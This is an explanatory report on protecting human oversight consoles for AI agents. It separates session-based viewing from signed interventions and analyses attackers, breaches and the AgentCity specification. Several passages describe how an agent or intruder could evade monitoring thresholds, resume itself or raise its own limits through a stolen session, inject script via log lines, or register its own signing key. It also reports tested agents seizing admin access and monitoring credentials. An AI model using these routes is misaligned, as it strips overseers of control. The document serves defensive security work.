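# Session Access for Viewing, Signatures for Acting: Securing Human Oversight Interfaces for AI Systems

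## What is separated from what in an oversight console?

An oversight console is a web interface through which the people responsible for an AI system watch it and intervene, for example by halting it, restarting it or changing its rules. Increasingly, these systems are agents, which use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by calling other software, for instance to query a database, send a message or pay a bill. The ability to control an agent through the console makes the console a target for attackers. One design for protecting it lets users view the agent's activity with an ordinary login, but accepts an intervention only if it is signed with a cryptographic key that the login does not provide.

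A supervisor might log in and find that an automatic guard has halted an agent that was matching supplier invoices against orders. The guard stopped it at its 41st tool call on a single task, one over the limit. *AgentCity* (2026), a specification for governing large groups of autonomous agents, sets the default limit at 40. In its pilot runs, 99 per cent of legitimate tasks needed 32 calls or fewer. The extra calls could mean that the invoices were messy, or that the agent is following an instruction somebody hid in one of them. The supervisor reads the log, checks what the agent was about to do next, and then has to decide whether to resume it.

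### Looking and acting

Until that decision, the supervisor has changed nothing. Logs, status displays and alerts are views. They give the supervisor information but don't change the agent's state, so a frozen agent stays frozen while the supervisor reads its log. A binding action is an intervention the system must obey. The usual ones are freezing an agent, resuming it, terminating a whole task, changing a safety threshold and clearing an emergency stop.

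Views need a login too, because a log can hold customer data, and someone who knows that the guard reacts at call 41 can stop at call 40. But an intruder who can only view still has to find another way to do damage. If they can also act, they could resume the invoice agent, which may put a hijacked program back to work with all its permissions, or freeze every healthy agent, which would halt the business.

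A changed threshold is probably the hardest of these interventions to notice. *AgentCity* allows a tool-call limit of up to 200. At that setting, the invoice agent would have continued past its 41st call without triggering an alert, and the supervisor would have had no reason to open the log. Whoever controls the binding actions therefore also has some control over what the views can show.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows the particular request. They want both checks for agents that call tools because an agent with a valid credential may still lack the authority for a specific action. They want both for low-risk reads as well as high-consequence writes.

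The same reasoning applies to people who give orders to agents. A rule such as "supervisors may resume agents" works only if the system has good evidence that the person asking is a supervisor. If that evidence is wrong, letting someone open a page of logs leaks information, which can be serious but doesn't change what the agent does, whereas letting them resume an agent allows it to act without a supervisor's approval. The audit log depends on the same evidence, because an entry naming a supervisor is only as reliable as the proof that the supervisor made the request.

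### Sessions, cookies and bearer tokens

An ordinary website has less of this evidence than its users tend to assume. HTTP, the protocol between browsers and servers, keeps almost no memory from one request to the next. A server that checked a password a second ago cannot tell from the next request alone that the same person sent it. Cookies fill the gap. Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), in *Cookies*, the current draft of the technical standard, give an example that transfers easily to a console:

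1. The supervisor logs in with a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, and the server checks them.
2. The server generates a random string, records that it stands for this supervisor, and sends it to the browser in a line such as `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`.
3. The browser stores the string. With each later request to that server it includes the line `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`.
4. The server looks up the string, finds the supervisor's name, and treats the request as the supervisor's.

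The session is the period in which the server goes on accepting the string. *Session Management*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that sessions are used because people would look for workarounds if they had to present their credentials continually. The chapter also requires the secret to contain at least 64 random bits, the length of the sixteen-character example above, which is too many for anyone to guess.

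Somebody might copy the secret, though, and a copy works as well as the original. Such a secret is called a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines the term for a related kind of access token: any party in possession of it can use it "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". A cloakroom ticket works the same way, because the attendant hands the coat to whoever holds the ticket.

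NIST describes cookies as short-term secrets that suit the length of a session and says they "are not authenticators". A session may never count as stronger evidence than the login that started it, though it may count as weaker. Sites must also ask users to authenticate again from time to time, because the person who logged in may have walked away. So even after a supervisor logs in with the best equipment available, the server relies on a string stored in the browser.

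Attackers can steal or exploit a cookie in several ways, but even a cookie that is never stolen has a weakness, because it isn't tied to the request it accompanies. The browser sends the same sixteen characters whether the request is to display the log or to resume the agent, so a server that relies on the cookie alone has the same evidence for both. NIST mentions an emerging specification under which the browser proves cryptographically that it holds the session secret, so a stolen copy is of little use. That proof still applies to the session, not to the particular action.

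### Key pairs, digests, signatures and hardware keys

A signature is evidence about one particular message. Making one requires a key pair, two matching values that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who may need to check a signature. Sharing the public key is safe because nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from it.

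A digest is a short fingerprint of a message, typically 32 bytes long, that a hash function computes. The same message always yields the same digest, and changing one character produces a completely different one. For the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two messages with the same digest, so a few bytes can identify a message of any length. Computing a digest requires no secret, so a digest alone is not evidence of who wrote the message.

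To sign a message such as "resume agent 7 on the invoice task", the supervisor's device computes the message's digest and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The message and signature go to the enforcement point, the component that will carry out the action or refuse it. The enforcement point checks the signature using the message and the supervisor's public key. If the check passes, someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. The check fails if an intruder changes the 7 to an 8 on the way, or attaches a captured signature to a different message, such as one that raises the tool-call limit to 200.

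A cookie sends the secret itself with every request, and the server must be able to recognise it. A signature is made with a private key that is never sent. The enforcement point needs only the public key to check it, so a thief who copies every public key stored there still cannot sign anything.

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key to sign this message, not that the key's owner signed it or that the owner read it first.

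A private key in an ordinary file is also easy to copy, so it would have much of the same problem as a cookie. A hardware key prevents this by storing the private key and signing inside a separate device or a secure chip in a phone or laptop. The computer sends it something to sign and receives only the signature. Malicious software on the laptop may still be able to request a signature, but it cannot copy the key for later use. Many hardware keys also require a button press or a PIN before they sign.

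### The separation, and what consoles commonly do instead

A session opens the views. Only a signature by a registered key moves the system.

"Registered" means that the enforcement point has a list of public keys whose owners may authorise binding actions. *AgentCity* describes nearly the same rule, with a password login for its logs and dashboard and a signature for everything binding, though its safety claims are still hypotheses that have not been tested in experiments. The supervisor with the frozen agent can open the alert and the log after a normal login. The resume button only prepares a message, and the agent stays frozen until the supervisor signs that message with their key and the enforcement point verifies the signature.

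Many approval systems work differently. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for companies that build agents, describes one common arrangement. An automated workflow reaches a risky step, issues a token for that step and pauses. An approval application picks up the token and shows a reviewer the decision, along with the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. The reviewer approves or denies in the same logged-in interface that shows the evidence. The application, which "holds the credentials", then passes the decision to the workflow, so reviewers do not normally contact the workflow themselves.

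The application calls the workflow when a request arrives in the reviewer's session, so the workflow receives nothing that only the reviewer could have produced. If an ordinary cookie maintains the session, someone with a copy of the cookie can trigger the same call. The log entry would include the reviewer's name and the time of the decision, as AWS recommends, but it would attribute the decision to the wrong person.

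AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning or the consequences. A console that requires separate credentials for viewing and acting can still show the log and the resume button side by side, as long as the session cookie alone cannot make the button work. For financial transactions, data deletion and external communications, AWS suggests that a company may want several reviewers or an "out-of-band" approval, which arrives over a channel other than the console. Such an approval no longer depends on the console's session alone, but whether it ties the reviewer to the exact action depends on what the reviewer sees and confirms on the other channel.

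### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, but it does not prescribe a signature. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article requires providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk to design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

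Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A compliant console therefore needs views for monitoring and interpreting, and binding actions for overriding and stopping. But the article contains no rule about how the system should verify who pressed the button. The closest rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

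A stop button behind a password therefore seems to fit the wording, at least for a system of modest risk. But oversight must be effective, and the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, so one could argue that a console falls short if anyone with a copied cookie can resume a dangerous agent. The article leaves the choice of mechanism open.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if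 their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Technical standards may supply some of the detail before then. Under the Act, a system that follows the official harmonised standards is presumed to comply. As of October 2026, only one of those for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development.

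## What can an attacker do with a supervisor's session?

A stop button behind a password may satisfy Article 14, so the case for requiring a signature depends on the attacks it prevents. At least six kinds of attacker could misuse a supervisor's access, and they differ mainly in how close they get to the signing key. Someone with a copied cookie may be far from the key, whereas malicious software on the supervisor's laptop can send requests to the key whenever the supervisor plugs it in.

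### From a copied cookie to a stolen key

The simplest attacker has only a copy of the session token. Such copies can come from infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for saved passwords and cookies and send them to their operators. In August 2026 infostealers took the login sessions of people who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, two-factor login did not protect them because the site issues the cookie only after that check. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions by signing the users out, but warned that this "doesn't remove the malware", so a stolen cookie may be the first sign of a compromised computer.

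On a console where the session authorises everything, an attacker who steals a supervisor's session can do whatever the supervisor can, from any machine, until the session ends. Requiring signatures for actions limits the attacker to viewing.

A hostile website can misuse a supervisor's session without seeing the token. If a supervisor visits the site while logged in to the console, the site can make the browser send the console a request. Browsers attach cookies mainly according to where a request is going, so the console may receive a valid cookie with a request the supervisor never intended. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. It is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary, here the browser, uses its authority for someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues discuss this problem in connection with agents. The website normally cannot read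 the console's reply, so the attacker has to guess what a valid request looks like and does not learn whether it worked.

Developers have good defences against forged requests from other sites. They can put a secret value in each of the console's forms and use the SameSite cookie setting, which tells the browser to withhold the cookie from many requests that other sites start. A carefully built console should resist the attack without signatures. Signatures help when a developer forgets to protect one of the forms, because the forged request arrives with a cookie but no signature.

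Hostile script inside the console's own page is harder to deal with. Consoles display a lot of text that other people or programs wrote, including log lines, tool results and file names. If the console inserts that text without neutralising it, the browser may run part of it as code, with the same access as the page itself. The browser attaches the session cookie to the script's requests, so the script can use the session even on the many sites that forbid scripts to read the cookie. The script cannot compute a signature, because the private key is outside the browser. It can still request one, perhaps when the supervisor expects to sign something, and show the supervisor a different action from the one the key will sign.

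An intruder who controls the console server has every supervisor's session and can act in any supervisor's name, even when nobody is logged in. The intruder can also change what all the supervisors see. If the same server carries out the interventions, requiring a signature adds little protection, because the intruder can skip the check. If the enforcement point is a separate machine with its own list of public keys, the intruder still needs an honest person to sign, and can try to get that signature by showing them a false log.

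Malicious software on a supervisor's computer may be able to see the screen, record what the supervisor types and use the browser. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) analyses this situation for a proposed device, not yet fully built, that signs on behalf of AI agents. To limit what malicious code can get signed, the device refuses requests from programs that its own software did not start, and it sends high-risk actions to a person for approval, possibly on another device. The first check is weaker on operating systems that cannot reliably tell which program started which. The analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine, so it doesn't settle how a console should cope with a laptop that the attacker controls completely.

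The last attacker has the hardware key and its PIN, or can force the owner to use it. The signature is then genuine, so the enforcement point accepts it. Requiring signatures also makes the key more worth stealing, because a console that relies on sessions alone would use the key only for login, if at all. A quorum helps because the attacker then has to obtain several signers' keys or force the signers to use them.

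| Attacker | What it can read | What it can do if the session alone authorises actions | Does requiring a signature stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has copied a session token | Everything the supervisor's views show, until the session ends | Any action open to the supervisor, from any machine | Yes. It has no key. |
| Hostile website | Normally nothing | Actions it can guess the form of, while the supervisor is logged in | Yes. The forged request has no signature. |
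| Hostile script in the console's page | Whatever the page can load | Any action open to the supervisor, while the page is open | Only in part. It can ask the supervisor to sign. |
| Compromised console server | Everything the console stores or displays, for all supervisors | Any action, in any supervisor's name | Only in part, and only if the check happens elsewhere. It can ask any signer. |
| Compromised supervisor's computer | The screen, typed passwords and the browser's cookies | Any action open to the supervisor, during the session or later with a copied token | Only in part. It can send requests to the key. |
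| Holds the hardware key or coerces its owner | Whatever the owner can open, if coerced; with the key alone, nothing unless it also serves for login | The same as the owner, if it can also log in | No. The signature is genuine. |

*AgentCity* claims that with its separation "a compromised web session cannot produce unauthorized governance actions". This is true of attacks that use a copied cookie or a hostile website, but the claim is too strong if a compromised session includes a page or laptop that the attacker controls, because the attacker can then show a misleading request to an honest signer.

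Even so, requiring a signature makes those attacks slower and riskier. If a session cookie were enough to act, an intruder with a copied one could resume twenty agents while every supervisor is asleep. A hostile script that needs signatures has to wait until a supervisor is at the console, and if the hardware key requires a button press for each signature, the script needs a press for every action. The supervisor may notice that the key needs a second press, or that an agent they meant to freeze is still running.

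### Three thefts and what they cost

CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests its customers' software. According to CircleCI (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus program did not detect it. The intruder copied the cookie of a session that the engineer had opened with two-factor login and used it remotely to impersonate the engineer. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for the company's live systems, so the intruder could reach those systems too.

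On 22 December the intruder took customers' tokens, keys and configuration settings. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program. The company learned of the problem on 29 December, when a customer reported suspicious activity, and shut off the engineer's access on 4 January. It then advised all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. By the time of its report, fewer than five customers had told CircleCI of intrusions into other systems, though the company could not check for itself whether the intruder had used the stolen keys elsewhere.

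The intruder could use the stolen session to create further credentials, which is a kind of binding action. Requiring a signature for that step would have stopped someone who had only the cookie. But this intruder had also had software on the laptop, and might have tried to get the engineer to approve a request. CircleCI adopted a similar remedy, requiring employees who kept access to live systems to pass additional authentication steps, which it intended to work even if someone stole a session again.

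An intruder at Okta, which manages logins for other companies, began with read access and ended up with sessions. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the intruder got into files belonging to 134 customers in Okta's customer support system between 28 September and 17 October 2023. Bradbury traces the access to a service account, which belongs to a system rather than a person. An employee had saved the account's password in a personal Google account, which was the most likely source of the leak.

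Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic, which customers send in when a page isn't working properly. The recordings contained live session tokens, and the intruder used them to take over the Okta sessions of five customers. Okta then revoked the tokens it found in the files. It also added a check that requires its customers' administrators to log in again when their network location changes, so a copied token is harder to use elsewhere.

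For 14 days, Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads because they were checking the log events created when someone opens a file from a support case. The intruder had used the support system's Files tab, which records a different event. The investigators found the downloads only after BeyondTrust, a customer, gave them a suspicious network address. An oversight console could easily have the same gap, for example if it records who opens a log on screen but not who exports it.

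Vercel (2026) describes a longer chain. An attacker compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool used by an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites. Through the tool, the attacker took over the employee's Google work account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then moved through internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are the settings a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. Vercel says the attack affected "a limited subset of customers" but gives no number. It considered the incident closed on 16 October 2026, about six months after announcing it.

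The intruder decrypted only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel recommends this marking because it protects a value from being read later. This suggests that a console can best protect a secret from a stolen session by having no view that can display it.

The way these thefts worked is relevant to consoles for overseeing AI. At CircleCI, a good login did not protect the session that followed it, and at Okta, anyone who could read the material also had the means to act. Neither company was running such a console, however, and the intruders were after data and credentials.

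### When the AI system is the intruder

If the frozen invoice agent obtained the supervisor's session on a console that requires only a session to authorize actions, it could resume itself or raise its own tool-call limit.

An agent has better opportunities to attack a supervisor's session than most outsiders, because it already works inside the organisation, often with credentials for internal services, and it writes much of the text that supervisors read. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both something an agent reads and a source of hostile instructions. Similarly, a console's log is something the supervisor's browser reads and can be a source of hostile code. If an agent writes code into a log line, on its own initiative or by following instructions in a document, that code could run in the supervisor's page if the console displays the line without sanitising it.

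Some agents also run on the computers of the people who supervise them. Ganesan describes coding agents that inherit whatever credentials are in a developer's environment, where the agent, any program it starts and any malicious software on the machine can read them. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan recounts, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools installed there to search for secrets. Those tools were following an attacker's instructions, but an agent that can read the disk where a session cookie is stored can get the cookie without any attacker involved.

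In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability gained administrator access to parts of its own research systems, according to its technical report. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI ran the tests with certain safeguards switched off and describes the conduct as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve them. An agent may therefore obtain the credentials of the system that monitors it without having set out to defeat supervision. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models broke into real systems during testing.

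The case for a hardware key is stronger if the attacker could be an AI agent. An agent that gains enough access to a computer can probably find the session cookie, read the logs and imitate the supervisor's clicks. But it cannot press a physical button, so it has to mislead or persuade a person to get a signature.

### What a read-only session still gives away

A thief whose stolen session only allows viewing can still read the logs. The invoice agent's log might show suppliers' bank details, prices under negotiation and the text of private emails. It may also contain credentials, if the console records each tool call in full, including the token that authorised it. The thief could then bypass the console and use that token directly on the payment system, much as the intruder at Okta used the tokens in the support files.

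The views also show how the safeguards work. By default, *AgentCity*'s dashboard alerts supervisors when one of an agent's anomaly counters passes 70 per cent of its limit. For a limit of 40 tool calls, that means the 29th call. Anyone who knows both numbers can keep a hijacked agent at 28 calls without triggering a warning or a freeze. The dashboard displays these counters as live gauges for each agent, so an intruder can watch the gauges instead of working out the rules.

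Freezes are a similar case. Under *AgentCity*'s default settings, three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. According to the specification, the threshold of three is a compromise that tolerates two mistaken freezes but also lets an attacker cause two anomalies without an emergency stop. An intruder who can see the list of freezes and their times knows how many more would trigger the stop and when the count will fall.

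The third kind of information concerns the supervisors. *AgentCity* logs every override with the address of the person who signed it, the type of action and a reference to the written justification. After a few weeks of reading such a log, an intruder would have a fair idea of who works at night and who approves nearly everything. The dashboard also shows how many tasks are waiting for human review. Together, the log and the dashboard would help the intruder choose which supervisor to deceive and a busy time to do it. A misbehaving agent could also use the log to learn which of its actions supervisors question and which they let through.

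Some of this information can be public. *AgentCity* makes the history of overrides publicly verifiable so that an outside auditor or regulator can reconstruct what the supervisors did without trusting their account. A stolen session then reveals less about the supervisors, but any attacker can read the public record without one. An organisation could publish past decisions after a delay and still restrict the live counters and the duty roster to people who need them. It could also require a fresh login for the most sensitive logs and end idle sessions quickly. Requiring signatures for actions doesn't protect any of this information, because an intruder can read it without signing anything.

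### How "read-only" stops being true

Web developers can break the separation by accident. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a page and usually a POST request to submit a form. By convention, a GET request only retrieves information, and other software relies on that. Browsers may load a link in advance to save time, and some email filters open the links in a message to check them for malicious content. If "mark this alert as resolved" is an ordinary link, any of these programs might resolve the alert before a supervisor has read it.

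A hostile website can also use such links to send requests that carry the supervisor's cookie. Under SameSite's common "Lax" setting, the browser withholds the cookie from most requests that other sites start, but still sends it when the user follows a link. Following a link produces a GET request, so a console that makes changes in response to GET requests remains exposed. A link that tries to resume an agent still fails because the request lacks a signature. The remaining risk is from changes that don't require a signature because the designers did not think of them as binding actions.

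An attacker with a supervisor's session might be able to acknowledge alerts. *AgentCity* calls its dashboard read-only, yet an emergency stop there produces a full-screen alert that "requires immediate adjudicator acknowledgment". The specification's list of signed override actions includes triggering and clearing an emergency stop, but not acknowledging one. If acknowledging only closes the alert on that supervisor's own screen, a session is enough authorization. If it silences the alarm for everyone or stops the system from calling a second person, an intruder with a copied cookie could keep the whole team from finding out about the stop.

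Other features that look harmless can have similar effects:

- Snoozing an alert, or assigning it to a colleague who is on holiday, delays the response to it.
- Changing the address that receives notifications diverts later warnings.
- Saving a filter on a shared dashboard can hide one agent from everybody who uses that dashboard.
- Creating an access token for a reporting tool can give an intruder a way in that outlasts the stolen session.

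Registering a new signing key is far more serious. If a session is enough to do it, the intruder can add their own key and sign whatever they like.

A developer can check each request a session can make by asking whether it would change anything for another supervisor or for the agent. If it would, the request does more than view. Requiring a signature every time someone marks an alert as read would be tiresome and probably unnecessary. The console can instead keep these marks private to each supervisor and leave the shared alarm on until someone signs an action that deals with it.

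## How does a console with this separation work, step by step?

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) presents most of its console in pseudocode, an informal notation that programmers use to plan software. The pseudocode has some gaps, but it is detailed enough to follow one signed action from a form on the screen to an entry in the log.

Ruan and Zhang designed the system for large groups of agents that belong to different owners and work together over the internet, where no single company can inspect everything. The agents propose and vote on the rules for a job, software enforces the rules, and people step in when something goes wrong. The rules are written as smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run exactly as written whenever somebody sends them a valid request. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so no single participant can quietly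 rewrite it. The smart contracts are the enforcement point for the human signers, whom Ruan and Zhang call adjudicators.

### The four parts of the console

The Logging Hub, one of two parts of the console meant for reading, is a record that the system can add to but not edit. An adjudicator can search it by agent, task, type of event, time or human owner, for example to find every freeze of the invoice agent in the past month. Events from the contracts stay on the blockchain permanently. Bulkier material, such as agents' negotiation messages, goes to IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds each file by a digest of its contents. Ruan and Zhang want this material kept there for at least 24 months, with a digest on the blockchain so that anyone can detect a changed copy.

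The Execution Dashboard shows a map of the current tasks, coloured by their state, and charts of progress, spending and the agents' reputation scores. It raises an alert when, for example, a task fails or a job makes no progress for more than twice the time a single task should take.

Users can log in to both of these parts with a username and password or through OAuth, which lets a company's existing login service confirm their identity. Neither part accepts binding actions.

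The other two parts are for acting, and they accept only signed requests. Adjudicators use the Rules Hub to change the system's settings. There are more than thirty settings, each with a default value and a permitted range. Adjudicators use the Override Panel to intervene in work already under way. They can also change settings from the panel, but it passes those changes to the Rules Hub, so all settings changes follow the same procedure.

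### Raising the anomaly threshold from 2 to 5

The `deviationThresholdSigma` setting in the Rules Hub determines how unusual an agent's behaviour must be before the automatic guard freezes it. The guard uses two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It measures how far the agent's behaviour differs from its usual behaviour, in standard deviations (sigma). The default threshold is 2, and an adjudicator can choose any whole number from 1 to 5.

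Ruan and Zhang calculate that if the scores of well-behaved agents follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2 freezes them by mistake in 2.28 per cent of checks. At a thousand checks a day, that is about 23 mistaken freezes, and somebody has to sign to undo each one. An adjudicator might therefore have an honest reason to raise the threshold to 5, which on the same assumption would reduce mistaken freezes to about one in 3.5 million checks.

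Raising the threshold makes the guard miss more attacks. If a hijacked agent's scores scattered around 4 with the same spread, a threshold of 2 would catch it in about 98 per cent of checks, and a threshold of 5 in about 16 per cent. The limit of 40 tool calls would still apply, but an invoice agent that follows a hidden instruction may need only three or four calls to do damage.

To make the change, the adjudicator fills in a form and writes a justification. The page then builds a payload with eight fields:

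| Field | Content in this example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `type` | ConstitutionalParameterUpdate | The kind of action |
| `paramId` | The identifier of `deviationThresholdSigma` | The setting to change |
| `oldValue` | 2 | The value now in force |
| `newValue` | 5 | The value the adjudicator wants |
| `justification` | A digest of the written reason | Ties the signature to that text |
| `adjudicatorAddr` | The adjudicator's blockchain address | The person who signs |
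| `timestamp` | The current time | When the adjudicator made the request |
| `missionScope` | GLOBAL | Every mission, or else one named mission |

The last field sets the scope to GLOBAL, so one signature loosens the guard for every agent in the system. A more cautious adjudicator could limit the change to the invoice mission (a mission is a whole job made up of many tasks).

The page sends the payload to the adjudicator's wallet, the program or device that holds the private key. The adjudicator confirms the request, and the wallet returns a signature. The page never receives the key. The payload follows the EIP-712 standard, which gives each field a name and a type so that a wallet can display them.

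Next, the page calls the Rules Hub contract and passes it the setting's identifier, the new value, the signature and the IPFS address of the full justification. The contract needs every field that the adjudicator signed to check the signature, but the call leaves out the timestamp, the scope and the digest of the justification. A working version would have to send those too.

The contract could fill in the old value from its own records. It would then also refuse a signature for a change from 2 to 5 if a colleague had tightened the threshold to 1 in the meantime, because the signature would no longer match.

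It is also unclear which account sends the request. Every request to a blockchain comes from an account, which signs it with its own key and usually pays a small fee. The pseudocode lists the adjudicator as the sender but has the web interface submit the request. If the adjudicator's wallet sends it, the adjudicator probably has to confirm twice, once for the payload and once for the transaction containing it. If a web server sends it from its own account, the contract has to ignore the sender and identify the adjudicator from the signature alone.

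On a public blockchain, other people may be able to see a request before it takes effect. This hardly matters when the request sets a new threshold, but Ruan and Zhang warn that someone who sees a pending freeze could rush a malicious step through first. One of their remedies is to send such requests privately to the computers that decide the order of transactions.

### What the contract checks

The Rules Hub contract makes four checks and refuses the change if any of them fails:

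1. The signature must match the adjudicator's registered address.
2. The adjudicator must have no conflict of interest within the scope of the change.
3. The new value must lie in the permitted range.
4. No mission in progress may have a lock on the setting.

The first check stops an intruder who has only a login. The second lets an adjudicator watch a mission but not sign for it when blockchain records link their address to an agent working on it. This check will miss anyone who owns an agent through an address that nobody has connected to them. It is also hard to apply to a global change, because Ruan and Zhang don't say whether owning an agent in one mission disqualifies an adjudicator from changing the rules for all of them.

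The range check would reject a threshold of 6 but allow 5. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold of 5 nearly disables the deviation check, so someone with a stolen key could still do most of the harm that an out-of-range value would do.

The fourth check exists because some settings must stay the same while a mission runs, and changes to them take effect at the start of the next one. The specification's table of settings doesn't mark which ones these are, so an adjudicator could not tell from it whether the looser threshold would apply to the invoice agent's current mission or only to later ones.

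Ruan and Zhang rate this setting as high risk, but none of the four checks depends on the rating. One signature is enough to change the setting, just as it is for a low-risk one such as the length of a bidding period.

If the request passes, the Rules Hub sends the new value to the guard's contract, which accepts thresholds from no other source. The Logging Hub records the setting, its old and new values, the adjudicator's address, the IPFS address of the justification and the number of the block (the batch of transactions) that contained the change. An auditor can later fetch the justification and compare it with the digest that the adjudicator signed, but only if a copy still exists, because the text cannot be recovered from the digest.

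### The other override actions

Besides changes to settings, the Override Panel has nine actions:

| Action | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Freeze an agent | Stops its work on a task |
| Resume an agent | Puts the frozen task back in the queue |
| Terminate a mission | Ends the whole job and takes deposits from agents whose tasks were running or had failed |
| Adjust an agent's reputation | Changes a score from 0 to 1,000 that affects its work and pay; below 100, by default, it cannot join missions |
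| Classify a freeze as a false positive | Removes the freeze from the count that leads to an emergency stop |
| Approve an output under review | Lets a task finish when only a person can judge its result |
| Reject an output under review | Marks that task as failed |
| Trigger an emergency stop | Halts the whole system |
| Clear an emergency stop | Lets the system run again, if at least two adjudicators sign |

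Each of them needs a signed payload from a registered adjudicator who has no conflict of interest and has not made too many decisions of the same kind in a row. Each also leaves an entry in the log, as does any change to a setting.

Some of these measures apply outside emergencies. Ruan and Zhang want a person to approve strategic recommendations, public announcements and legal documents before the work continues, so an adjudicator might sign many times on an ordinary day.

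The list is also incomplete. Elsewhere in the pseudocode, addresses authorised through the Override Panel can ban an agent, veto or release a mission's final output, pay money out of the system's treasury and change what the agents that run the rule-making may do. Ruan and Zhang say that every action in the panel requires a signature, but they wrote out the procedure only for the nine actions in the table and for changes to settings. Anyone building the system from their plan would have to make sure that other functions, such as the payout function, get the same checks.

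The supervisor of the invoice agent would have a similar problem, because the function that resumes an agent puts its task back in the queue but doesn't reset the count of tool calls, which stands at 41. Unless some other part of the system resets the count, the agent's next call brings it to 42 and the guard freezes the agent again. The supervisor would then have to sign a second action to raise the limit, which, with a global scope, would weaken the guard for all the other agents too.

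### What a stolen login can do here

These steps show that Ruan and Zhang's central claim, that a compromised web session cannot lead to unauthorised actions, holds in some cases but not others. A thief with a copied cookie may be able to open the Rules Hub form, enter a 5 and have the page build a payload, but has no wallet with a registered key, so the request fails the contract's first check. A forged request from a hostile website fails at the same point.

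The claim doesn't cover a hostile script in the page. Such a script could wait until the adjudicator wants to resume an agent, then send the wallet a payload that raises the threshold instead. The signature would be genuine, and all four checks could pass.

The separation might also help when the console fails, because the contract relies on the signature and not on the website. An adjudicator whose console is down, or who no longer trusts it, could in principle build the payload with other software and still freeze an agent. A supervisor who can act only through a logged-in page doesn't have that option.

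### Which keys count, and where they are kept

Everything so far depends on the private key being hard to copy, but Ruan and Zhang are inconsistent about how it should be stored. In one place they require a "hardware wallet or equivalent strong custody". In another, the page requests the signature through "MetaMask or compatible hardware wallet interface". MetaMask is a software wallet that usually runs in the browser and can keep the keys on the same computer. Malicious software there might be able to copy the key file and record the password that unlocks it, which would let the attacker sign without the adjudicator.

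MetaMask can also forward requests to a hardware wallet, and Ruan and Zhang may have had that arrangement in mind. But the contract cannot enforce the use of a hardware wallet, because a signature looks the same whichever kind of wallet made it. An organisation that wants its adjudicators to use hardware keys has to inspect the device when it registers the key.

Registration has a more serious gap. The Override Panel recognises an adjudicator by checking that the address has the type "monitor" in the system's register. In the pseudocode, whoever registers an address chooses its type. The register function checks that the applicant has a well-formed identifier, has named a responsible person, is not already registered or banned, and has paid a deposit (about $12.50 for adjudicators in the prototype). It doesn't check that anybody has approved the applicant as an adjudicator. Read literally,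 the plan lets a stranger register their own key and start signing override actions.

This is almost certainly an oversight, since Ruan and Zhang expect adjudicators to have a computer science degree and ten hours of training, which makes no sense if anyone can join. It would be easy to fix, for example by requiring existing adjudicators to sign for each new one. Until then, an intruder can join as an adjudicator without stealing a session or a key.

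### How much of this has anyone tested?

Ruan and Zhang present *AgentCity* as a specification and call its safety claims "hypotheses pending empirical validation". They describe the experiments as in progress in the main text, but as not yet carried out in an appendix. They plan 40 runs with 200 agents each, then more with 50 to 1,000 agents. So far they have reported only small pilot studies, which used simplified stand-ins for the contracts. They promised results in a revised version and in a separate empirical paper, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

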